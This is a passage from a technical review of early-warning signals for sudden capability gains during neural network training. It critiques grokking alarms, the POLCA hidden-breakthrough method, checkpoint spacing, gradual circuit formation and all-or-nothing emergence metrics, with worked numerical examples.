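Xu fitted the lead times to a power law, t^a, where t is the step at which the network grokked. The exponent a was 1.18 on SCAN (R² = 0.990, 11 runs), 1.13 on the Dyck task (R² = 0.908, 14 runs) and 1.27 on arithmetic (R² = 0.97, 43 runs). Because all three exceed 1, Xu concludes that the lead takes up a larger share of the time before grokking in slower runs, up to 95–97%.

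But the lead is t minus the step of the alarm, so any alarm that always comes early will give a lead close to t and an excellent fit. If the alarm had gone off at step 1,000 in every run, the fitted exponent for the same 11 SCAN runs would be 1.21 and R² would be 0.985. This fixed alarm would also have come before grokking in the twelfth run and in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. I chose step 1,000 with hindsight, and a fixed alarm would also go off in runs that never grok. Still, the power law is not evidence that the defect contains information about when a network will grok.

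### Why shrinking gradients can raise the defect

For small steps, the gradient on batch B after a step on A is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of curvatures on batch B. Substituting this and the matching expression for A into the definition gives

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖).

The defect's numerator contains a curvature times a gradient and its denominator contains two gradients, so the defect scales roughly as curvature divided by gradient size. If the gradients become ten times smaller while the curvature stays the same, the defect becomes about ten times larger.

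The alarm can go off even when the loss on each batch is a fixed quadratic bowl. In this example, both bowls have their minimum at zero, with a curvature of 2 along the steep axis and 1 along the shallow axis, and the second is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the first. At distance d from the minimum along the first bowl's steep axis, the formula gives D ≈ 0.158/d. The defect rises twentyfold, from about 1.6 at d = 0.1 to about 32 at d = 0.005, and passes 20, so both conditions hold. The only change is that the weights moved closer to a minimum the two batches share, as they do when a network finishes memorizing its training examples.

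This is more complicated in real classifiers such as Xu's networks, which minimize the −log *p* loss, because much of the curvature also shrinks as the network becomes confident. The defect then rises only if the gradients shrink faster than the curvature. That can happen because gradients from different examples partly cancel when averaged, while their positive curvatures add up. Xu's procedure rescales the measurement when gradients become too small for the computer's numerical precision, which suggests that very small gradients were at least a practical concern.

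A shrinking weight norm would add to the effect. For scale-invariant weights, halving the norm quadruples the curvature and doubles the gradients, so the defect doubles. Xu trained most of the networks with a weight decay of 1.0, which at a learning rate of 0.001 halves a weight in about 700 steps if gradient updates don't oppose the decay.

### The controls were not silent

If shrinking gradients raise the defect, the defect should also rise in networks that memorize and never generalize. The paper on SCAN and Dyck reports "0 false positives" among six control runs without weight decay, but that is the number of controls that grokked. The paper does not give the number in which the alarm went off.

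In the more informative arithmetic paper, two of the six operations never grokked, yet their defect grew to between 30 and 50 times its early baseline, well past the rule's tenfold threshold. When Xu removed weight decay, operations that normally grok failed to generalize, but their defect showed comparable growth. Xu therefore calls the onset of growth necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

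A higher threshold could separate the two groups in the main arithmetic comparison, where every grokking run eventually exceeded 500 times its baseline and no non-grokking operation passed 47. But the curves overlap early on, so waiting for the higher value would shorten the warning. It would also not help with the runs without weight decay, and at high learning rates it would probably miss most of the events.

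Xu offers another signal that separates the groups better, the gap between the second and third largest squared singular values of the recent weight updates. These values measure how much the updates extend in different directions. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average, and in only one of the 12 without it, a run that grokked very late. This signal also depends on scale, because making every update 6.3 times smaller would shrink the gap 40-fold without changing the pattern of directions. The two groups differ in weight decay, so the signal may be detecting that rather than grokking. Runs on the two operations that don't grok even with weight decay would be better controls.

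### What the interventions add

Xu's best evidence against the idea that the defect is a by-product comes from experiments that alter the gradients. In the arithmetic networks, Xu identified the 16 or so directions along which the attention weights had mostly moved, then weakened the part of the gradient outside them. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Weakening the gradient outside 16 random directions by 25% to 75% changed the timing of grokking by less than 50 steps.

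The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. Sixteen random directions out of about 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so this control multiplies nearly the whole gradient by one constant. The optimizer, a version of Adam, cancels that constant, so the control should cause almost no delay whether or not the learned directions are special. Complete removal also prevented grokking when the directions were random.

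Experiments that increased the defect gave different results on each task. On arithmetic, all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time despite repeated pushes along the directions in which the order of steps mattered. On the Dyck task, a single push cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the available steps, but with milder noise the model grokked at step 8,500. Xu describes that as about 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but that run took 9,500 steps, so the gain was about 11%. Unmodified runs with other seeds took up to 17,500 steps, so an improvement of 1,000 is hard to distinguish from chance.

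These results support the view that networks need gradient components outside a few dominant directions to grok. They don't show what made the defect rise, because a network can need those components even if shrinking gradients produce most of the signal. Recording ‖g_A‖ and ‖g_B‖ at each measurement would largely settle this and would take no extra computation. If D multiplied by the gradient size stays flat when the alarm goes off, the curvature has not changed and the alarm went off only because the gradients became smaller.

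## Sudden changes hidden inside a smooth average

A mechanism can form abruptly and still go undetected, because a signal averaged over a lot of data may barely change. Olsson and colleagues expected this to happen with arithmetic.

### One hundred drops that make a straight line

Suppose a network forms 100 mechanisms one after another, and each lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats. At step t, the part of the loss that mechanism k has yet to remove is

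0.02 / (1 + e^((t − m_k)/1,000)).

This is a logistic, or S-shaped, drop with its midpoint at step m_k. The midpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Each drop goes from 5% to 95% complete in 2 × ln 19 × 1,000 steps, or about 5,900, which is fairly sudden in a run of more than 100,000 steps.

About six drops are under way at any time, and together they lower the loss by 0.02 nats every 1,000 steps. Away from the ends of the run, this rate varies by less than one part in a million. The loss therefore falls by 2 nats in an almost straight line, and no alarm rule could find any of the 100 events in it.

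The drops disappear into the smooth curve because they are wide compared with the spacing between their midpoints. If each took a tenth as long, with the midpoints still 1,000 steps apart, the loss would fall about 19 times faster at a midpoint than halfway between two midpoints, and the curve would look like a staircase. The regular spacing also helps hide the drops. If the midpoints were placed randomly, the rate of decrease would typically vary by about 40%, but a faster stretch would only show that several midpoints were close together by chance. If 10,000 randomly placed drops of 0.0002 nats replaced the 100 larger ones over the same period, the variation would shrink to about 4%.

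Averaging the loss over fewer tokens can reveal a drop that the overall average hides. If each mechanism helps with a different 1% of the tokens, a mechanism that lowers the overall loss by 0.02 nats lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats. But it is hard to know which tokens to group together.

### Smooth curves with steps underneath

Trained networks can behave much like this example. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones at two particular positions in a string of bits is odd. The loss on each task fell sharply, and generally fell earlier for tasks that came up more often. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. Minniti and colleagues have not tested this picture on natural language,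 and they doubt that it covers every complex skill, since some may develop gradually.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, report a closer counterpart to the straight line. They trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. The network learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the overall loss fell almost linearly. They also tracked the loss on individual tokens as a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on 300 billion tokens of real text. The average loss was smooth, but the loss on many tokens stayed level, dropped within a limited period and then levelled off again.

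Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss to estimate when these drops happened. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured loss. But the fitting procedure returns a midpoint for any curve, including a noisy one with no real step, so the match doesn't show that every token had a sudden change.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for sudden changes without grouping tokens in advance. They record each token's loss separately and cluster tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes, assuming that tokens that improve together depend on the same skill.

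A token can also depend on several skills. In a second experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each task combined its own computation with one shared by other tasks. The loss on one task dropped partway when the network learned one computation, and again when it learned the other. Clustering whole loss curves would put this task in a single group. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's loss a second time, by direction in weight space, using POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

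A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. At regular intervals in training, Kangaslahti and colleagues add the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, after excluding the directions they already have. Between two checkpoints, POLCA assigns to direction b a change in token x's loss of about

(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

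plus a correction for curvature. If the loss rises by 0.3 nats per unit along b and the weights move back by 0.1 units, POLCA assigns b a fall of 0.03 nats. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss along b.

The weights often just oscillate along the most sharply curved directions. To remove such directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any along which the average projected loss rises over the whole run. Within each remaining direction, they discard the tokens whose projected loss rises, which removes about half the tokens. They then cluster the remaining tokens' projected loss curves, one direction at a time, with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned.

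To date a break in a curve f, they choose the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if its tokens' average break date comes after the overall loss flattens.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

The main test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers over 10,000 steps. Its loss flattened at around step 1,000. The loss on each of the answer's four digits fell at a different time. The network also had to learn to carry a 1 when the column to the right added up to 10 or more.

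When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered 5,000 answer digits by their exact loss, the clusters largely matched digit position but did not separate carries from other additions. At most 51% of the digits in any cluster involved a carry, which is close to the share in a random group. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place in 45% of sums and the hundreds place in 49.5%. POLCA did separate carries, with one cluster along the second direction made up of 90% carries and the best cluster across all 50 directions made up of 97%.

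Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA with an older method, Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which divides the loss among individual weights. They also ran POLCA with random directions and with directions computed from the checkpoints in shuffled order.

| Curves clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51% | 0% |
| LCA, 50 largest weights | 79% | 1.9% |
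| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, standard directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The carry clusters are very unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm could not return a cluster with fewer than 150 members, and a random group of that size would rarely contain more than 60% carries. But random directions did nearly as well as the standard ones on this measure, although their best cluster captured fewer of the carries. Splitting the loss by direction therefore matters more for separating carries from other additions than which directions are used.

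### Grammatical patterns in English

The second test used a 40-million-parameter transformer that Kangaslahti and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They followed 12,600 tokens, measuring every 200 steps. Of 30 directions, they removed four along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. (They describe adding one direction every 750 steps, which would give only about 19 in a run of this length.)

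A cluster's label is based on the parts of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. The label counts as simple if one or two parts of speech cover 70% of the cluster, for example if more than 70% of its tokens follow a comma. Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its projected loss moved in the opposite direction to that of a cluster of similar phrases in lists.

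Clusters based on the exact loss changed suddenly only very early in training, whereas some POLCA clusters changed suddenly later. The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no baseline for how often a random group of tokens would receive a simple label. A direction also counts if just one of its clusters receives such a label, and nouns and punctuation are common in any English text. The paper doesn't report what share of the English model's clusters had hidden breakthroughs.

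### How many of the breaks are real?

Splitting one loss curve by token and direction produces many thousands of curves, and each is another place where noise could look like a break. The break formula doesn't filter out these false breaks, because it finds a maximum in every curve, however small. If the curves were pure noise over 10,000 steps, about 90% of the break dates would fall after step 1,000. A cluster of such curves would have an average break date near step 5,000 and would count as a hidden breakthrough.

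The formula also has a sign problem. On a falling curve, the expression is largest where the fall ends, but Kangaslahti and colleagues say it finds the start. Unless their code reverses the sign, a drop from step 900 to step 1,100 could count as hidden, even though it began before the overall loss had flattened.

Random directions produced hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters, so the measured curves did not behave like pure noise. The random-direction control is the most useful one in the study, but it may underestimate the number of false breaks. A random direction mixes millions of weights regardless of curvature, while the standard method selects directions where the loss curves sharply and the weights are prone to oscillate, so late fluctuations could be larger along the selected directions. The shuffled-checkpoint control doesn't rule this out, because it also selects sharply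 curved directions.

A projected loss can also fall without any improvement in the network. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, a + b, and falls by 1 nat for every unit the sum rises. If a rises by 0.5 while b falls by 0.5, the network still computes the same function, but POLCA assigns a fall of 0.5 nats to a and a rise of 0.5 nats to b. The filtering step would keep a, whose projected loss fell, and discard b, whose projected loss rose. Some hidden breakthroughs could be half of such a cancelling pair.

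To distinguish such cases from new mechanisms, an experimenter would need to test the network's behaviour, for instance by reversing the movement along one direction and measuring whether carrying gets worse. Kangaslahti and colleagues reported no such test, no comparison with simulated noise and no repetition with other seeds. The 35.5% is therefore the share of clusters that met their definition, and it is unknown how many of those contained a real event.

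Repeated runs are a good check because noise should not produce the same break twice. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) recommends them for the related question of whether sudden drops in single-token losses between smaller and larger models are real or due to noise. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compared the curves for a million tokens across five runs of a 124-million-parameter model, each with its own seed and data order. A token's smoothed curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens.

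Part of that closeness comes from the overall level of the curves, since a hard token has a high loss in every run. But the step at which the model learned a token also had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, on a logarithmic scale, so many of the changes in exact token losses seem reproducible. Researchers could test POLCA the same way by comparing its groups of tokens and their break dates between runs. The directions would be harder to match, because two networks can implement the same function with different weights.

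### A method for finished runs

POLCA cannot yet provide a warning because it analyses stored checkpoints after training ends. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose which directions and tokens to keep by comparing the start of the run with its end, and they cluster complete curves. The break formula also needs the loss Δ steps after the break, and a later maximum can replace an earlier one until the run ends.

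An operator might still be able to use a finished run to monitor the next one, by taking groups of examples from the first and tracking the loss on each group during the second. This needs only ordinary loss measurements. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two networks on the arithmetic expressions with different mixtures of easy and hard examples. The orders in which the two networks learned the examples had a correlation of 0.87, although the order was less consistent for examples learned late. Tracking groups would work for mechanisms that change the exact loss on a group, but perhaps not for carrying, which Kangaslahti and colleagues could not recover from exact loss. A drop in a group's loss would also tend to give little or no lead time.

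### Changes that fall between checkpoints

Like averaging over data, computing any signal from checkpoints can hide a sudden change. A temporary change can begin and end between two checkpoints. A lasting change appears as a difference between neighbouring checkpoints, but the measurements cannot show when between them it occurred.

Infrequent measurement can turn a correct warning into a missed detection. The median lead time of Howe's previous-token alarm was 975 steps. If an operator measured only every 5,000 steps, an alarm and an event that far apart would fall between the same two checkpoints about 80% of the time, and the operator would discover both at once.

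The gaps between checkpoints are often widest late in training. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start but 25,000 apart by the end. One of the 5,900-step drops from the example could fit within the last gap. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the language model BERT, found that several abilities appeared to improve at the same moment in ordinary training but one after another in a modified run. The paper notes that the simultaneous improvements came later, when checkpoints were less frequent, so the spacing might have made separate events look simultaneous.

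The Pythia models have closely spaced checkpoints early in training and then one every 1,000 steps (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used the early ones to follow the billion-parameter model as its grammatical accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 1,900. A change of the same length later in training would contain only one or two checkpoints.

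Even the early checkpoints have gaps between them. Howe found a jump in copying in five Pythia series at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous saved checkpoint is at step 512, or about 1.1 billion tokens. The jumps could have happened up to several hundred steps apart and still received the same date, so their agreement is less precise than it looks.

This error matters most when it is about as large as the lead time. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) estimates that sparser checkpoints can shift the apparent low point of its signal by a few hundred steps. In that study, the low point still came before the network learned each of the hard tasks at every checkpoint density tested. If a warning came only 300 steps ahead, the same shift could place the alarm after the event.

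## Mechanisms that form gradually

Saving checkpoints more often or tracking smaller groups of tokens can reveal a sudden change that averaging had hidden. But if a mechanism forms gradually, an alarm that detects only sudden changes will miss its formation, however fine the measurements are.

In the simplest case, a single weight w starts at 0 and is trained on the loss ½(1 − w)² with a learning rate of 0.001. Each step closes 0.1% of the remaining gap, so the loss halves about every 350 steps and falls fastest at the very start. The weight reaches half its final value at about step 690, 90% at about step 2,300 and 99% at about step 4,600. None of these points stands out on the curve as the moment of formation, so an experimenter can date it only by choosing a threshold. Choosing 99% instead of 50% changes the date by a factor of almost seven.

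In a real network, gradual formation can mean that one circuit slowly gets stronger, that one solution slowly replaces another, or that the parts of a circuit come together before they affect behaviour.

### Circuits that strengthen behind a flat score

Boaz Barak and colleagues gave an early example in 2022, using a task called sparse parity. The network is given a string of n bits and has to determine whether the number of ones among k of them is even or odd, without being told which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. Accuracy therefore stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps.

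Barak and colleagues argued that training makes gradual progress during the flat stretch, although it looks like a blind search. The gradient is slightly different for weights attached to relevant bits, so training amplifies those weights a little at a time. The largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat. Researchers call a quantity like this a progress measure because it tracks the approach to an ability that doesn't yet show in ordinary scores.

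In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures for a one-layer transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. They first worked out the finished network's algorithm, which represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies and adds them by combining rotations. They then measured the loss on two altered versions of the network's output across the training checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the contribution of those frequencies, and for the excluded loss, they removed only that contribution.

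The network had memorized its training examples after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss on the training examples rose, so the network was relying more and more on rotations even for sums it had already memorized. The ordinary loss on unseen examples stayed high during this period and fell sharply only between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorized solution. A detector of sudden changes in that loss would have gone off about 8,000 epochs after the circuit began to form.

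Nanda and colleagues could compute both measures only because they already knew which frequencies mattered, and networks trained from other seeds use different frequencies. They also tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over all frequencies, which requires less knowledge of the particular network. That measure rose sharply only during the final phase, too late to give much warning.

There is less evidence of steady strengthening in language models. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures how strongly individual features, which are recognizable patterns in the hidden states, affect a model's answers at different checkpoints. Because it compares three checkpoints at a time, it can show that a feature became more important, but not whether this happened steadily or in one jump between two checkpoints.

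### A general solution that gives way to a memorized one

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned one solution and then moved to another. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on prompts like those used for Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, but with 16 (x, y) pairs and eight numbers in each x. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of M weightings, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and trained one more on an unlimited supply for comparison.

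A network can predict y in two ways. The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the weighting from the earlier pairs alone:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

X and Y hold the earlier pairs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. The formula works equally well for weightings that never appeared in training. The memorizing solution instead averages the M training weightings, giving each a share proportional to

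exp(−(its total squared error on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²).

If one weighting's total squared error is 1 higher than another's, its share is about 1/55 as large. This solution is the most accurate possible on the training tasks, but it gets worse on new ones.

At intermediate values of M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorizing solution, so their loss on new weightings fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this by analogy with the trade-off between loss and complexity in Watanabe's formula, which favours the simpler solution early in training and the more accurate one later. They support this with LLC estimates for the two solutions.

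The loss curves need not contain a step during such a replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's prediction is a mixture of the two solutions, with a share s from the memorizing one. Each solution is the best possible predictor on its own kind of task, and the mean squared error of any other predictor exceeds the best by its mean squared distance from the best. Therefore

loss on new tasks = ridge loss + s²D,

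loss on training tasks = memorizing loss + (1 − s)²D′,

where D and D′ are the mean squared differences between the two solutions on new tasks and on training tasks. Let s rise evenly from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the network has already made 19% of its eventual gain on the training tasks but suffered only 1% of its eventual damage on new ones. Halfway through, the figures are 75% and 25%. An operator who watched only the training loss would see a smooth improvement while the general solution disappeared.

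An operator who also measured the loss on new tasks would notice late, since an alarm set at 5% of the eventual damage would go off only when s reached 22%. Tracking s itself would give an earlier warning, and Carroll and colleagues did something similar by measuring how far each transformer's predictions were from both solutions. This is possible only because both solutions are known exactly. Their other method, principal component analysis, doesn't need the solutions in advance. It summarizes the predictions of all the transformers along a few main directions, and the second of these corresponded to the difference between the two solutions. But the first two directions together capture only 27.5% of the variation, and someone still had to interpret them.

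Singh and colleagues reported a related shift in 2024, in transformers that classify items from examples in the prompt. According to Carroll and colleagues, those networks gradually moved from using the examples to recalling memorized labels, and lost the ability to handle new labellings. The shift might still consist of small, sudden steps. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a network relies more on memory than on the prompt examples for a given class once it has seen enough data for that class. If different classes reach that point at different times, the average across classes would change gradually even if each class switched abruptly. Measuring each class separately would show whether the individual switches are gradual or abrupt.

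### Parts that form before they have an effect

Some mechanisms have almost no effect until several parts exist. Suppose the effect is the product of two weights, a and b, as when one attention head writes information that another must read. Let the loss be ½(1 − ab)², the learning rate 0.001, and both starting weights 0.001. At first, each weight grows by about 0.1% per step, doubling roughly every 690 steps.

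After about 5,100 steps, each weight has reached 16% of its final value, but their product has reached only 2.5% of its final value and the loss has fallen by 5%. Over the next 2,450 steps, the loss falls by another 90% of its starting value. The loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a drop, although the weights grew at a steady percentage rate throughout the plateau. If the mechanism had three parts instead of two, each could reach 10% of its final strength while the combined effect was still at 0.1% of its final strength.

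The induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' language model developed in a similar way, since its heads began to share directions thousands of steps before the scores for working induction heads moved. The standard measure of such sharing multiplies the matrix through which the first head writes by the matrix with which the second head reads:

composition score = ‖W_read W_write‖ / (‖W_read‖ × ‖W_write‖).

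The score is high when the second head reads from the directions that the first head writes to. It depends only on the weights, so it can rise before the heads' attention patterns change on any text.

This assembly starts at around step 2,000, but the nearest LLC stage boundaries are at steps 900 and 6,500. In *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Hoogland wonders whether the fall in the LLC as previous-token heads form is related to heads composing. The heads started to share directions about 4,500 steps before the LLC began to fall, so any link would have to involve a later part of the assembly.

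### A sudden gain in grammar

Some mechanisms do form abruptly, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* documents one in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. One head might link a verb to its object, and another a noun to its adjective. To measure this specialization, the researchers inferred a grammatical structure from the attention patterns and calculated how often it connected a word to the correct partner.

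In three runs with different seeds, this attention score rose sharply at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The score then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. During the second part of the drop, the model became much better at preferring grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Because the internal structure formed before the measurable ability, an alarm on the score would have given some warning of it.

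The researchers also changed how much the network attended to grammatical partners by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. With the penalty applied throughout training, neither the rise in the attention score nor the gain in grammatical ability clearly occurred. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone because it shows the ability depended on the structure during training.

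The penalized runs had their own break in the loss at around step 6,000, which the study interprets as the network adopting an alternative strategy. An alarm on that break would have been false for someone monitoring the arrival of grammar. The learning rate was still warming up then and may have contributed, though the ordinary runs had the same warm-up and their main break came later.

The experiment also suggests that the way a network is trained can affect how abruptly it improves. All three ordinary runs used the same learning rate, warm-up and batch size. Their agreement shows that the drop doesn't depend on the seed, but better settings might have produced a more gradual improvement. Repeating the runs at several learning rates would test this.

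### Jumps produced by the score

A gradual improvement can look sudden because of how researchers score it. Quanta Magazine reports that 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks to test language models of different sizes. Performance improved smoothly with size on most tasks, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scores. Slides by the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) summarize the reasoning, which starts from the probability that each token is correct. If each token in a ten-token answer has a loss of L nats, the model gets a given token right with probability e^(−L) and the whole answer right with probability e^(−10L).

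| Loss per token | Probability of one correct token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

The loss halves from each row to the next, but the share of fully correct answers in the last column barely changes at first and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one run. A monitor that records only fully correct answers could therefore raise an alarm for a jump that never happened in the network. The alarm would also be late, since the probability of a correct token had reached 61% before 1% of the answers were right.

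In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, who helped popularize the idea, addresses the objection that emergence depends on the metric and concludes that it does not convincingly debunk the phenomenon. The two positions are partly about different things. If a program has to run or a sum has to be correct, the all-or-nothing score measures what matters to the user, so a jump in it is a real change in usefulness, but it is not evidence of an equally sudden change inside the network.

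*Sudden Drops in the Loss* replies more directly for changes during training. The breaks in BERT remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so an all-or-nothing score cannot explain them. The breaks also remained when the researchers plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the step number.

Even a continuous measure can make steady growth look abrupt. In the two-weight example, the product ab grows by about 0.2% per step for thousands of steps. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it looks flat and then shoots up. A report of an abrupt change should therefore specify the quantity and the scale.

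The choice of time axis also affects how sudden a change looks. *Crosscoding Through Time* followed a rise in grammatical accuracy in a Pythia model. The rise took about 1.3% of a run of 300 billion tokens, which seems sudden, but it takes up about 29% of a logarithmic axis starting at the first step.

### How common is gradual formation?

Researchers who use the LLC to look for sudden transitions don't claim that every important change is sudden. When a forum reader asked why dangerous capabilities should appear in discrete transitions, Hoogland replied that his group did not necessarily expect all of them to. He considered the sudden ones the most important place to start because nobody can anticipate them, which makes them more dangerous. He also pointed out that a part of the network can strengthen steadily while its effect on the overall computation does not, as with the two weights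 a and b.

His reason for starting with sudden transitions seems only partly right. A capability that develops slowly gives people more time to notice it, but only if they measure something that reveals it. Someone who looked only at the training loss could miss the disappearance of the general solution in Carroll and colleagues' transformers. Conversely, a progress measure can reveal a sudden capability in advance.

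*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) presents the theory behind the LLC as a conversation between a questioner, Alice, and a hesitant expert, Bob. A sceptical commenter wrote a continuation in which Alice objects that transitions probably happen everywhere all the time, since performance is often an average of many S-shaped curves. The commenter personally expected the most important behaviours to be spread across a large fraction of the weights, and to form either without transitions or through a huge number of tiny ones that blur together.

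If there are many tiny transitions, a finer signal might separate them, as POLCA is meant to do, but if there are none, there is nothing for such a signal to detect and a different kind of monitor is needed. The commenter offered the prediction without an experiment and described their own familiarity with the field as low.

A mathematician involved in the LLC research accepted the concern about the number of transitions and offered the refined LLC, which measures individual components, as the response. In another discussion, a proponent said the approach could fail if large transitions are easy to see even without new tools and all the transitions relevant to safety are too small to detect with reasonable resources. The refined LLC helped reveal a bracket-matching circuit in a small language model, which is some evidence against that outcome, but a single circuit is little evidence of how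 common such cases are.

Participants also disagreed about how long transitions take. The sceptic thought that all known transitions took more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic axis, while a defender of the theory expected most to take relatively few steps. The formation of induction heads is the standard example of a sudden transition, but it was only moderately sudden in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, where it took 17% of training on a linear axis and about 6% on a logarithmic one.

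The published examples probably overstate how common abrupt formation is, because jumps attract more attention than slow changes. A fairer survey would select mechanisms from a fully trained network without looking at their training history. Researchers would then remove each mechanism at successive checkpoints and record how long its effect took to grow from 10% to 90% of its final value. The distribution of those durations would show how many of the mechanisms a detector of sudden change could detect.

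### Alarms based on a level

For a gradual change, an operator can set an alarm to go off when a measured quantity reaches a fixed level. In the two-weight example, a threshold of 0.001 on the product ab would trigger the alarm at about step 3,450, around 1,600 steps before the loss has fallen by 5%. The rule works whether or not anything sudden happens, but someone has to choose the quantity and the level beforehand.

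Earlier runs can help set the threshold for an alarm. When the BERT researchers rewarded attention to grammatical partners, grammatical ability began to improve before the attention score levelled off. They suggest that the structure may only need to reach a certain strength for the ability to develop. They also found that the attention score did not correlate with ability across ordinary runs with different seeds. A threshold might therefore be used to predict that an ability is about to develop, but not how good the model will become at it.

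Noise affects the timing of a level alarm more when the change is slow. The uncertainty in the crossing time is roughly the measurement noise divided by the slope of the curve. If a score rises from 0 to 1 and each measurement has an error of about 0.02, the uncertainty is about 20 steps for a rise that takes 1,000 steps, but 2,000 steps for one that takes 100,000. A single noisy measurement can also cross the threshold far too early. A slow change leaves time to average 25 independent measurements, which reduces the timing uncertainty fivefold, to about 400 steps for the slower rise.

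Choosing the quantity is harder. To do so, Nanda and colleagues needed a nearly complete account of the finished network, while Carroll and colleagues could write down both competing solutions in advance. For a familiar mechanism such as induction, an operator can reuse a score from earlier networks. For an unfamiliar one, the best substitute may be a broad set of behavioural tests with continuous scores, but these can detect slow improvement only in abilities that someone thought to test. A threshold on the LLC has the same problem, because an operator can't tell which ability an LLC value corresponds to until someone has linked the two in earlier runs.

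## False-alarm and miss rates measured on small models

Howe's alarm for induction heads is a level alarm that goes off when a first-layer head reaches a previous-token score of 0.10. To measure how often the alarm is wrong, Howe trained 118 small language models, 33 of which could not develop induction. Howe also analysed 466 existing grokking runs.

Howe's preprint is unreviewed and has a single author. Howe pre-registered the predictions as time-stamped commits in a public repository that Howe controls, which is weaker evidence than a registration held by a third party. Howe calls some of the tests blind because he or she fixed the rule before the runs existed, but Howe also trained and scored the runs. The preprint does list its failed predictions, several of which count against its main rule.

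### Scoring an alarm as a forecast

Howe's protocol allows one alarm per run, based only on the measurements made up to that point, and dates the event by the absolute criterion for copying. Howe chooses thresholds on one set of runs and scores them unchanged on another.

An alarm at step 1 would have the longest possible lead time, so Howe compares lead times only among rules that go off in at most 5% of negative runs. With fewer than 20 negative runs, a single false alarm exceeds 5%, so the cap allows none. Howe requires at least five negative runs on each side of every split. Howe added this requirement after a failed fit with only one negative run, where any rule that happened not to go off in that run would have passed.

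Negative runs differ in why the event is missing:

- **Out of budget.** The run would have reached the event with more training.
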